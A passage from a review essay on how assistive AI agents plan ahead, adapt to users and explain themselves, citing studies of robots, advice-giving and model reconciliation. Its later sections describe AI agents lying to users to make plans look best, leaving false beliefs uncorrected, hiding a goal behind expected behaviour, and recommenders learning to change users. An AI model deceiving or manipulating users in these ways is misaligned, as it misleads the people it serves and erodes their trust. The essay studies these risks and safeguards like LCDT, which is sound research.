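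If the two partners turned in different directions, the table did not move. The disagreement used up a turn, but it gave the robot evidence about its partner's adaptability, the probability that she would switch to the robot's plan. The robot considered five possible values for this probability, from 0 to 1, and gave more weight to the low values when she kept to her own plan and to the high values when she switched. It kept pushing for the better plan with people who seemed adaptable and gave in to the others.

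The experiment used 69 people recruited online, who clicked buttons and watched videos of the table turning. All of them had initially preferred the worse plan. In the final round, 57 per cent of those with the adaptive robot finished with the better plan, compared with 26 per cent of those with a robot that had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036).

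A third robot never gave in, so everyone who worked with it had to adapt to finish the task. Participants trusted it less than they trusted the adaptive robot (p = 0.048), but their satisfaction did not differ significantly. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that the interaction may have been too short to affect satisfaction. As with the menus, the study did not test the same robot with a short planning horizon.

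The robot's model of the person also needed enough memory. In a pilot with 30 people, the robot assumed that they considered only the previous turn. In 23 per cent of cases, the two partners kept switching plans at the same time, like pedestrians trying to pass each other. When someone returned to their original plan, which the robot had just adopted, the robot mistakenly inferred that the person was adapting to it. The main experiment used a memory of three turns.

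Adaptability, like acceptance probability, leaves out what the user believes, so it does not explain why someone adapts. Several people who went along with the robot's better plan did not know why it was better and guessed at the robot's reasons. One suggested that "maybe the robot could not move backwards". Someone who believes that might cooperate in this task and then get in the way in the next one if the robot has to reverse.

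### Advice worth holding back

Good advice can also cause problems later. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) simulates, without data from people, an assistant whose user pays less attention to it after receiving advice she didn't need.

In the simulation, the user makes a series of decisions in familiar and unfamiliar situations. The assistant's advice is always right, but the user follows it with a probability that depends on her engagement. Each unnecessary piece of advice reduces her engagement by 30 per cent of its current value, so five in a row reduce it from 1 (full engagement) to 0.17. When advice saves her from a mistake, or she makes a mistake without the assistant's help, her engagement rises by 30 per cent of the gap between its current value and 1.

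The assistant cannot observe the user's engagement, so it estimates engagement from her decisions and searches ahead to a set horizon. In a run of 100 decisions, with the situation changing after every 20, the user was right 91 per cent of the time with this assistant, 85 per cent with one that always gave advice and 77 per cent with one that never did.

Steyvers and Mayer also tested situations that changed at random, and they varied how well the user did without help. The table shows how often the user was right.

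| Unaided accuracy in familiar situations | Planning assistant | Always advises | Never advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 80.6% | 60.1% |
| 80% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |
| 70% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 50.1% |

The first row is weak evidence for looking ahead. A user who is always right in familiar situations gains nothing from advice there, so even a one-step assistant would stay silent if speaking carried any penalty. The second row is a better test because advice in familiar situations helps a little immediately, so a one-step assistant would always give it. The planning assistant withheld it and gained 1.9 percentage points. In the last two rows, the advice was useful enough that the planning assistant always gave it too.

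The benefit of looking ahead is therefore small in this simulation, and it depends on how engagement actually changes. The model assumes the user can tell what she would have decided without the assistant, which would often be difficult. When she ignores the assistant, engagement also does not show whether she thinks it is wrong or thinks it only repeats what she knows.

### What mixed-initiative systems leave out

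An older way to prevent too much advice is to penalize the assistant for interrupting. In his 1999 principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, Eric Horvitz recommended that a system weigh the expected benefit of stepping in against the disruption it causes. The designer then needs to know how disruptive the user will find the interruption. Steyvers and Mayer's assistant doesn't need this penalty, because its plan already accounts for the mistakes the user will make once she stops listening.

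Gori and colleagues call Horvitz's approach myopic because it counts only immediate costs and benefits. Such a system can update its estimate of the user's goals, but it has no reason to act just to improve that estimate. It also cannot recognise when the user rejects an album only to teach it something.

A designer could partly correct this by adding a penalty for annoying advice or a bonus for useful questions. A fixed penalty may work well enough if each interruption is about equally annoying, but a fixed bonus would work badly for the preview, whose value falls from 1.3 points to nothing as the assistant becomes surer about its user. To set the right bonus each time, the designer would have to work out how the answer could change later decisions, which is the calculation an agent makes when it plans further ahead.

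### When one step is enough

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) proves that a short-sighted assistant loses little in a class of problems where it does not know the user's goal. The paper measures this loss as regret, which is how much less reward the assistant earns than one that knew the goal from the start.

Before each of the user's actions, the assistant offers help with one possible action, for example by opening a door or suggesting a shortcut to a folder. If she thinks that action is good, she takes it and gains 1 point. Otherwise she ignores the offer and carries on as she would have without it. An assistant that knew her goal would earn her a point every time, so regret is the number of offers she ignores.

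The short-sighted assistant rules out goals that don't fit what she has done. It then offers the action that would suit the largest share of the remaining probability. Each ignored offer at least halves that probability:

1. If the offered action suited at least half of it, her refusal rules out that half.
2. If the offered action suited less than half, so did the action she took instead, because the assistant had offered the most widely suitable one. Only goals that fit her action remain.
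3. After n ignored offers, the remaining goals had a combined starting probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. Her true goal is among them, so if its starting probability was p, n is at most log₂(1/p).

Averaging over all the goals g gives

expected regret ≤ Σ p(g) log₂(1/p(g))

The right-hand side is the entropy of the goals, which measures how uncertain the assistant is at the start. If the user is looking for one of eight equally likely albums, she will ignore at most three offers. If one album has a probability of 0.9 and the other seven share the rest equally, she will ignore at most about 0.75 offers on average.

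Planning further ahead does not always help much. Fern and colleagues constructed a problem in which every assistant has an expected regret of at least half the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals, or 1.5 ignored offers for eight goals. They also proved that the short-sighted assistant is optimal when the user has only one acceptable action in each situation for each goal.

The guarantee also holds when the agent is wrong about which goals are common. An assistant that treats all eight albums as equally likely will never have more than three offers ignored, even if the user nearly always wants the same album.

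Looking one step ahead works here because the user reveals her goal as she pursues it, whatever the assistant offers, so the assistant doesn't need to give up any immediate help to learn it. In a test with 12 graduate students, short-sighted assistants opened doors for people walking through a grid to fetch something. They reduced the number of actions people needed by 51 to 55 per cent. Opening doors at random would have reduced it by 25 per cent, and knowing the goal by 78 per cent.

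### Help that is hard to ignore

The proof assumes that the user can do the task competently alone, that she recognises and uses good help, and that bad help never leaves her worse off. The photo assistant's reorganisation breaks the third assumption. With two equally likely types of user, the entropy is 1, so the theorem would allow one wrong offer. In Fern and colleagues' setting, that mistake means missing one point. In the photo library, one wrong reorganisation loses 6 points, and the assistant could have earned 3 by removing duplicates instead. If the mistake permanently deletes photos, the loss could be far greater, and a limit on the number of mistakes is a poor guide to the damage.

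The second assumption fails when a user worried about her originals undoes help that would have served her well. The third fails less obviously in Steyvers and Mayer's model, where the user is free to ignore advice, but receiving it makes her less likely to follow the next piece. Fern and colleagues' model leaves out such effects because it assumes the user is unaware of the assistant and its beliefs.

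A designer can sometimes make the assumptions true by restricting what the assistant does. In Fern and colleagues' second test, the assistant helped people cook from recipes. It could fetch ingredients and mix or heat them, but it was not allowed to pour them into the bowl, because pouring is irreversible. Similarly, the photo assistant could build its new albums as a copy and leave the old folders alone. The user could then ignore albums she didn't want, and the assistant would have less need to predict her reaction.

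Harmless actions are still not enough if the user's ordinary work reveals nothing about her. For more general problems, Fern and colleagues used a rule that scores each action as if the assistant will learn the user's goal one step later. If the photo assistant applied this rule to the user's understanding, it would rate waiting at 5.7 points, the average it could earn if it knew which type of user it had. That is more than either job is worth, so if waiting taught it nothing, it would wait forever. Fern and colleagues did not test assistants that ask questions, but they expected that a little look-ahead would be enough for them.

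### Planning far and committing to little

An agent can look far enough ahead to see what it might learn and still commit only to the first action. Todi and colleagues' program, for example, simulates several changes to a menu but chooses only the next one. The photo assistant would plan as far as the finished albums but commit only to the preview.

Testing the user's understanding with a preview limits the damage when the distant part of the plan is wrong. Suppose the preview is useless as a test because the user handles it correctly with probability 0.55 whether or not she understands the reorganisation. The assistant expects 4.3 points, but it will reorganise 55 per cent of the time for no good reason and average 2.89, only 0.11 less than if it had removed duplicates at once. If it had tested her understanding by emptying her folders, a wrong guess could have lost it 6 points.

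The price of looking ahead is computation. In Fern and colleagues' method, the time grows exponentially with the depth of the search. Suppose the photo assistant has four possible actions, each with two possible reactions from the user. There are 512 possible sequences over three steps and more than a billion over ten. The measured costs, all with simulated users, were also considerable:

| Task | Least look-ahead | Most look-ahead |
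|---|---|---|
| Opening doors | 54% of actions saved, 0.03 seconds per action | 62% saved, 2.6 seconds |
| Cooking | 64% saved, 0.01 seconds per action | 65% saved, 1.0 second |
| Menus, full simulation | 7.9 seconds for 4 steps | 39.0 seconds for 10 steps |
| Menus, neural network | About 7.8 seconds for 4 steps | About 7.8 seconds for 10 steps |

Deeper search did not significantly improve results in the cooking task. The gain in the door task may also be overstated, because the assistant planned with the same model of behaviour that generated the simulated users. With a less accurate model, the gain might have been smaller.

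The neural network saves time by estimating the value of a future menu instead of simulating what follows. Todi and colleagues trained it in advance on simulations. It found helpful changes in 89.6 per cent of cases, slightly less often than full simulation did.

Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot also computed its plan in advance, which was manageable with 3,670 possible states. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the person's memory, so remembering five turns instead of three would multiply that number by 16. Advance planning also works less well for an assistant that keeps revising its model of the user, because each revision can make the stored plan out of date.

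The photo assistant could use less computation by searching deeply only through actions that could give it new information. Three previews in a row have only eight possible sequences of results, and the assistant could use a rough estimate for the jobs that follow. It would still find that two more previews can be worthwhile after a first failure, without simulating every way to tidy the library.

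## Changing the user's model: explanation, teaching and manipulation

A preview helps the photo assistant find out what its user believes. The assistant may also want to change what she believes, particularly when its best plan would puzzle her. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, it can either do what she expects, which usually means following a worse plan, or change her expectations by explaining itself.

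### Conforming or explaining

Suppose this user knows her originals are safe but doesn't see why the assistant has to empty her folders first. She can think of two ways to reorganise the library that look quicker. The figures are invented.

| Way to reorganise the library | Time she expects | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Empty the old folders, then file everything | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Move each photo straight to its new album | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
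| Rename the old folders and swap photos between them | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |

She doesn't know that her storage service re-uploads any photo that is moved individually and rebuilds its search index whenever a folder is renamed.

The assistant could do what she expects. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati call a decision explicable if it is optimal in the user's model of the agent. Both of her alternatives qualify. The assistant would choose renaming, which takes 7 minutes, 3 more than necessary.

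Model reconciliation keeps the plan and changes the user's model. The method starts with a plan that is optimal in the agent's own model and searches for changes to the user's model that would make the plan optimal there too. Those changes are the explanation. Here, the shortest complete explanation contains both facts, because if she learned only one, she would still prefer the alternative it didn't rule out. If each fact takes her one minute to read, explaining and then emptying the folders takes 6 minutes, which is better than renaming. If each takes two minutes, the total is 8 minutes and the assistant should rename.

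The choice can also depend on how far ahead the assistant plans. If each fact takes three minutes to read, a single reorganisation takes 10 minutes with explaining and 7 with conforming. But if she remembers the explanation, she needs it only once, so three reorganisations take 18 minutes with explaining and 21 with conforming. An assistant with a planning horizon of one reorganisation would conform every time and never teach her anything.

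A minimal explanation corrects only the beliefs that make the current plan look wrong, so the plan can look wrong again when the user learns something new. In Chakraborti and Kambhampati's example, a robot has to photograph a swimming pool inside a damaged building. When its supervisor asks why it is taking such a long route, it tells him about rubble in two places. He later discovers that a wall near the pool has collapsed, which seems to open a shorter path, and the robot has to add that rubble blocks that path too. A monotonic explanation avoids this by giving facts that ensure nothing true he learns later can make the plan look worse than an alternative. In this building, a different pair of facts is enough.

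### Explanations as steps in a plan

*A unifying framework for expectation-aware AI planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) combines the two options in one planning problem. Each action has two sets of effects, those the agent predicts and those the user expects. The planner also has explanatory actions, which change the user's model. It can then compare "state both facts, empty the folders, file the photos" with "rename the folders" like any two plans.

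Ordinary actions can change her model too. The assistant might move one photo and let her watch the upload bar for half a minute. If that teaches her the first fact, the assistant only has to state the second, and the job takes 5.5 minutes instead of 6. Earlier methods searched through possible versions of the user's model and could not plan such demonstrations. In theory, the new method is no harder than planning without an observer, though that can already be slow.

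The assistant still needs to know what she believes at the start. If it is unsure which of the two facts she is missing, it can state both, so that the explanation works for every model she might hold. But if she already knows one of them, hearing it again wastes a minute. The assistant can also tell when an explanation is sufficient by using the easiest and hardest versions of her model, which Sreedharan and colleagues use to check plans.

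The assistant can avoid this by first asking whether she already knows the fact. Suppose the question takes 15 seconds to answer, telling her the fact takes one minute, and there is a 0.5 chance that she already knows it. Asking first then takes 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 minutes on average, which is less than the one minute needed to tell her without asking. If the chance that she knows is below 0.25, the assistant should skip the question.

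### One extra action

Users may not notice help they did not ask for. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability*, designed a robot that takes this into account when it plans. Its help must reduce the user's work, and the user must be able to see that it does. The robot also limits the time the user spends following what it is doing.

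In the main example, a commander needs a medical kit but doesn't know which room it is in. The robot puts the kit in a wagon, shows her the contents and leaves the wagon in a room where she can fetch it. The planner could leave her fewer steps by making the joint plan longer. In one problem she would have needed 15 steps alone. The robot could reduce this to 3 with a joint plan of 14 steps, or to 5 with a joint plan of 8.

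Kulkarni and colleagues ran two online studies, with 31 and 27 usable submissions. Each participant read two illustrated scenarios, and the robot took one extra action in one of them. In the first study, it showed the contents of the wagon. In the second, it announced that four rooms were empty. Participants rated ease from 1 (very hard) to 7 (very easy).

| | Study 1, without the action | Study 1, with it | Study 2, without the action | Study 2, with it |
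|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the robot was helping | 6 of 31 | 25 of 31 | 6 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Ease of the workload | 3.22 | 5.96 | 2.74 | 5.55 |
| Ease of making a plan | 3.45 | 6.06 | 3.55 | 5.85 |

These differences are large, but the comparison made large differences likely. Without the extra action, participants did not know where to look, so the task was harder. They also saw both scenarios, which draws attention to the one thing that changed, and they never worked with a robot. The studies are good evidence that people need to see help to recognise it, but they don't show how an agent should explain a step that looks harmful.

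The robot in the second study also hid something from the commander, who wanted to find all the medical kits on the floor. It collected two, left one for her and took the other away. By then, its announcement about the empty rooms was true, and it led her to the remaining kit, but it also kept her from learning that there had been a second. Kulkarni and colleagues treat this as sparing her unnecessary detail. Whether she would agree presumably depends on why she wanted all the kits.

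### Teaching people to predict a robot

*Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) presents AI Teacher, a program that plans a series of lessons about a robot. The program represents the user's model as probabilities over rules the robot might follow. For example, a user might think that a rescue robot always does the nearest job first or always fetches the patient first. A lesson in which the robot drives past the patient to put out a distant fire counts against both rules. The program looks several lessons ahead and chooses those that should most increase the share of situations in which the user can predict the robot's next action.

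Twenty-four people each learned about three simulated robots: a rescue robot, a robot that moved around a room with five doors, and one that sorted recycling. They had 25 examples per robot and one of three ways to use them:

- In the direct version, a program chose all the examples.
- In the custom version, participants set up situations themselves and asked what the robot would do.
- In the hybrid version, participants could divide the 25 examples between AI Teacher's lessons and their own questions.

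Participants then predicted the robot's action in 20 situations and got 75 per cent right on average. They scored higher with the hybrid version than with the direct one for all three robots, and the gap was largest for the recycling robot (90 per cent against 68 per cent). But the teaching method had no statistically significant effect on how well participants predicted actions (p = 0.17) or understood the robot's objectives (p = 0.22). Only their ratings of the learning experience differed significantly, and the result was barely below the 0.05 threshold (p = 0.049).

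It is also hard to tell how much AI Teacher's model of the user contributed. The direct version used an older algorithm to choose its examples, so the hybrid differed from it in more than interactivity. People who chose all their own examples did about as well as those who used the hybrid. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that users may know the gaps in their own knowledge better than the program's model can predict them. The program also assumed that each lesson changed a user's beliefs as its formula predicted. An obvious improvement would be to update its estimate of those beliefs from the user's answers to the quizzes it already gave.

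People found the robot in the room with doors the hardest to learn, although its world had only 400 possible states, compared with about 80,000 for the recycling robot. It sometimes moved backwards, which people did not expect. An agent deciding what to explain should therefore probably look for behaviour that contradicts its user's assumptions, even when the task seems simple.

### When aligning beliefs costs too much

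An explanation is useful to a planner only if it changes what the user will accept. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) models this with a "centaur", a decision-maker that is half human and half AI. At each step the AI proposes an action, and the human either allows it or overrides it. Overriding takes some effort, so she does it only when her own choice seems better than the AI's by enough to justify that effort.

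In one simulation, an AI drives someone to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, where she would take control and stop, then regret it later. The AI can avoid the shop with a detour of two extra steps. It has to learn from her overrides how tempted she is and how much effort overriding takes her. If overriding is very easy, she always gets her doughnut. If it takes moderate effort, the AI learns to take the detour and she lets it. If it takes a lot of effort, the AI can drive straight past the shop.

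The AI changes her behaviour here without changing her beliefs about the AI. She had asked for help eating healthily, so the detour serves her own goal, but an AI that preferred the doughnut shop could use the same calculation equally well.

Çelikok and colleagues also consider a case in which the human's beliefs are the obstacle. A rover has to collect good rocks and can measure them from a distance. The AI knows that the sensor is accurate, but the human thinks it is poor and overrides any attempt to collect a rock based on a distant reading. The AI can try to convince her by measuring repeatedly. Suppose the sensor is right 95 per cent of the time and she thinks it is right 55 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, one good reading makes the AI 95 per cent sure that a rock is good, but her only 55 per cent sure. She needs 11 more good readings than bad ones before she is 90 per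 cent sure, so it might be quicker to drive to every rock.

According to their theorem, informative observations can bring two sets of beliefs together, and so can randomness in the world, which makes old differences of opinion matter less. In the rover example, the rocks never change, so only measurements can bring the beliefs together, and each one takes time. The evidence for this trade-off is the worked example and the theorem. The trade-off could not arise in the simulations, because both parties could always see the whole situation.

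If the photo assistant's user distrusts previews, showing her five more may take more of her time than the faster reorganisation would save. In that case, conforming to her expectations is the better choice.

### Language models that explain themselves

Planners of this kind choose among messages that a designer has written, but a language model can write its own and adapt them during a conversation. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose using this ability to help people understand the model itself. In interpretability, the study of how AI systems produce their behaviour, they call a method agentic if the model takes the initiative over several turns of conversation, keeps an estimate of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses it to improve the user's mental model of the system.

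In one hypothetical example, a chess program teaches a player an idea that no human has used. It finds out that she understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then sets puzzles slightly beyond what she can do. In another, researchers switch off parts of a model while it explains what is changing. To deceive them, it would have to keep its explanation consistent with what they could see inside it.

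The paper reports no experiments. It proposes testing a user's understanding by asking her to predict what the model will do in new cases, which is how Qian and Unhelkar tested their participants. Their results are a reason for caution, since planned lessons did not clearly work better than letting users ask their own questions. A language model might teach better because it can respond to a confused answer. But its explanations may be less reliable than examples of a robot's real behaviour because, as Kim and colleagues point out, models often cannot correctly explain their own behaviour.

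A test would also need a comparison group using the same model without its estimate of what the user knows. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could stand in for users during development, but regard real users as the final test. They also recommend that the model write a summary after each conversation, so that other people can check what it taught.

The method depends on the model cooperating. Kim and colleagues accept that it could miss important behaviour if a model is trying to deceive its user, and they think examining the model's internal workings may be more suitable when the stakes are high.

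### When a false explanation scores higher

Model reconciliation aims to make a plan look best to the user, and a false statement can sometimes do this in fewer words. In the photo example, the assistant could say, "The old folders are damaged, so I can only empty them all at once." This rules out both alternatives in a minute. The job then takes 5 minutes instead of the 6 it takes with the true explanation, so an assistant that minimised the user's time would choose the lie if it were among its possible messages.

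Chakraborti and Kambhampati show the same thing with the robot and the pool. The true explanation needs two facts about rubble, but the robot could tell a lie that needs only one statement. It could deny that a door exists, which they call a lie of omission because it removes something from the robot's own model, or invent an obstacle behind the door, which is a lie of commission. If the robot can choose freely what to say, its plan doesn't even have to be the best one in its own model.

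Lies of omission are the easiest to compute, because the agent only has to look for facts to deny, but they work only for some of the beliefs a user might start with. Lies of commission are harder to compute than the truth. The agent can find a true explanation by searching only the differences between its model and the user's, but to invent something it may have to consider every combination of statements from both models. If each model contains 20 facts and they differ on 4, there are 16 possible sets of true corrections and more than a trillion combinations to search for a lie of commission. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers would have to program either kind of lie deliberately. This is reassuring for planners with a fixed list of true messages, but less so for a language model, which can produce a plausible excuse without such a search.

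An agent can also benefit from a misunderstanding without saying anything false. Suppose the user wrongly believes that renaming folders deletes their captions. She already rejects renaming, so the assistant has to explain only the repeated uploads, and the job takes 5 minutes. The shortest explanation leaves her false belief in place because correcting it would take another minute. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that dialogue can make this easier by revealing gaps in the user's knowledge that allow a shorter explanation. They list such omissions as the one exception to their claim that deception requires deliberate programming.

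Behaving as the user expects can also be dishonest. In another version of the example, the robot climbs over the rubble because its supervisor expects it to take that route. He thinks its goal is to get a photograph, but its actual goal is to spend the afternoon by the pool. The best plan is the same for both goals, so he predicts the route correctly but is wrong about its purpose. An agent that measured only whether its user was surprised would not detect this mistake.

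Chakraborti and Kambhampati discuss when a lie might benefit the team. They compare this with medicine, where doctors once accepted deception as a tool but now use it less because it erodes trust. They argue that a designer who wants an agent to deceive users for their own benefit should get their consent in advance. For most assistants, it would be simpler to allow only true messages and penalize the agent for false beliefs the user still holds. The designer would still have to decide which false beliefs matter, because correcting all of them would take too long.

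### Hidden incentives to change users

An agent that learns from results may influence its users even if nobody wrote a list of messages for it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a news recommender that is rewarded for predicting what people will click. It can improve its predictions, or it can change its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The incentive to change users is hidden if the recommender does not act on it, for example because it learns only from the immediate result of each recommendation. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the scoring stays the same.

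They tested this with a small game in which an agent chooses between two actions, "cooperate" and "defect". Cooperating loses half a point now but adds one point to the next step. An agent should therefore cooperate if its discount factor, the weight it gives the next step, is above 0.5. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should always defect. Cooperation here stands for the unwanted behaviour of accepting a loss now to change the situation later.

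Simple learning programs with a discount factor of 0 almost always defected, as their designers intended. The researchers then added an outer training loop that ran many copies of the program, replaced the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best and varied their settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each copy still optimised only for the present step, but the outer loop selected copies that did well over time.

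Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs with a discount factor of 0. The program usually repeated its last action, so it mostly defected after defecting (with a result of −0.5) and cooperated after cooperating (with a result of 0). This misleading correlation made cooperation look better than it was for a program that counted only immediate rewards.

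Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose articles changed what readers liked and which readers stayed. With the outer loop, the recommender learned to predict clicks faster and more accurately, but readers' interests also drifted further and the mix of readers changed faster. The extra drift appeared only once the recommender was more than 60 per cent accurate. The simulation is weaker evidence about real recommenders because the researchers built it so that showing an article always increased interest in its topic.

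One proposal, called "context swapping", was to move each copy of a program to a different environment after every step, so that no copy could benefit from its own earlier influence. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but did not work well in the news simulation.

A similar problem could affect the photo assistant. Suppose its developer tries many versions for a month and keeps those whose suggestions users approve most often. One version might score high because it explains its plans well, and another because it has tired its users into approving everything. The developer would keep both, although neither planned beyond its next suggestion.

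### Can a short horizon prevent manipulation?

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, an online essay on AI safety, gives the main argument for a short horizon. Deception is hard to define and harder to detect in a very capable system, so it suggests ruling out planning ahead, which is broader and easier to specify. Non-obvious deception usually requires an agent to plan ahead and wait for its chance. An agent that always does what is best right now has no reason to behave well for a month to exploit its user's trust later.

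The essay also explains why a fixed time limit is a weak safeguard. Nobody knows how to choose the limit, because a low one makes the agent incompetent and a high one leaves room for deception. It also cites Krueger and colleagues' finding that a discount factor of 0 does not reliably remove the incentive to influence the future.

A short horizon also doesn't prevent lies that bring an immediate benefit, and may even encourage them. The lie about damaged folders saves the user one minute today. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that she finds out next month and then spends 20 minutes checking the assistant's other work. The expected loss is 2 minutes, so the assistant would tell the truth if it took next month into account, but would lie if its horizon ended with the current job.

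LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, limits which influence an agent considers when planning, instead of how far ahead it plans. An ordinary causal planner predicts the effects of each action, including how other people will respond. An LCDT agent cuts the last link in any causal path from its action to another agent's decision, or to its own future decisions, and assigns those decisions fixed probabilities that do not depend on its action. It makes this cut only when choosing an action, so it can still learn an accurate model of how people respond to it.

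For the photo assistant, this would mean predicting the same chance of an undo whether it emptied the folders or left them alone. The assistant would then see no point in lying to the user, because it would not expect a lie to change what she does. For the same reason, it would see no point in giving a true explanation, showing a preview or asking a question. According to the essay, such an agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it". It would not teach its user either, since teaching works by changing what she later decides, and it would have no reason to avoid steps that alarm her.

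Allowing a little influence does not solve this. The essay considers a version of LCDT that cuts the link only after the agent's influence has passed through one other decision, but even that version chooses deception in one of the test problems. The essay therefore recommends LCDT mainly for agents that imitate or simulate others, which can be useful without influencing anyone.

Readers of the essay raised further objections. One imagined an LCDT agent that burns a person's kite. The agent knows the kite is gone but must still predict that the owner will probably keep flying it. Such an agent might do great harm to people for a small gain, because it ignores how they would react. Another reader objected that an agent can leave a person's choice alone but change the consequences, for example by swapping the wires behind two buttons before she presses one. The method also requires the agent's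 model of the world to label people as agents. It doesn't protect a person whom the model represents only as a collection of smaller parts, none of which counts as an agent.

An assistant that must explain itself has to be able to influence its user, so neither a very short horizon nor LCDT suits it well. A designer could instead change what the assistant gains from influencing the user. For example, the designer could reward an explanation only if it helps the user predict what the assistant will do in cases the explanation did not mention, and give no reward for her approval. A user who believed the lie about damaged folders would wrongly predict that the assistant could not add a photo to one of them, so the lie would reduce the assistant's reward. This works only if someone thinks to test the user on that case.
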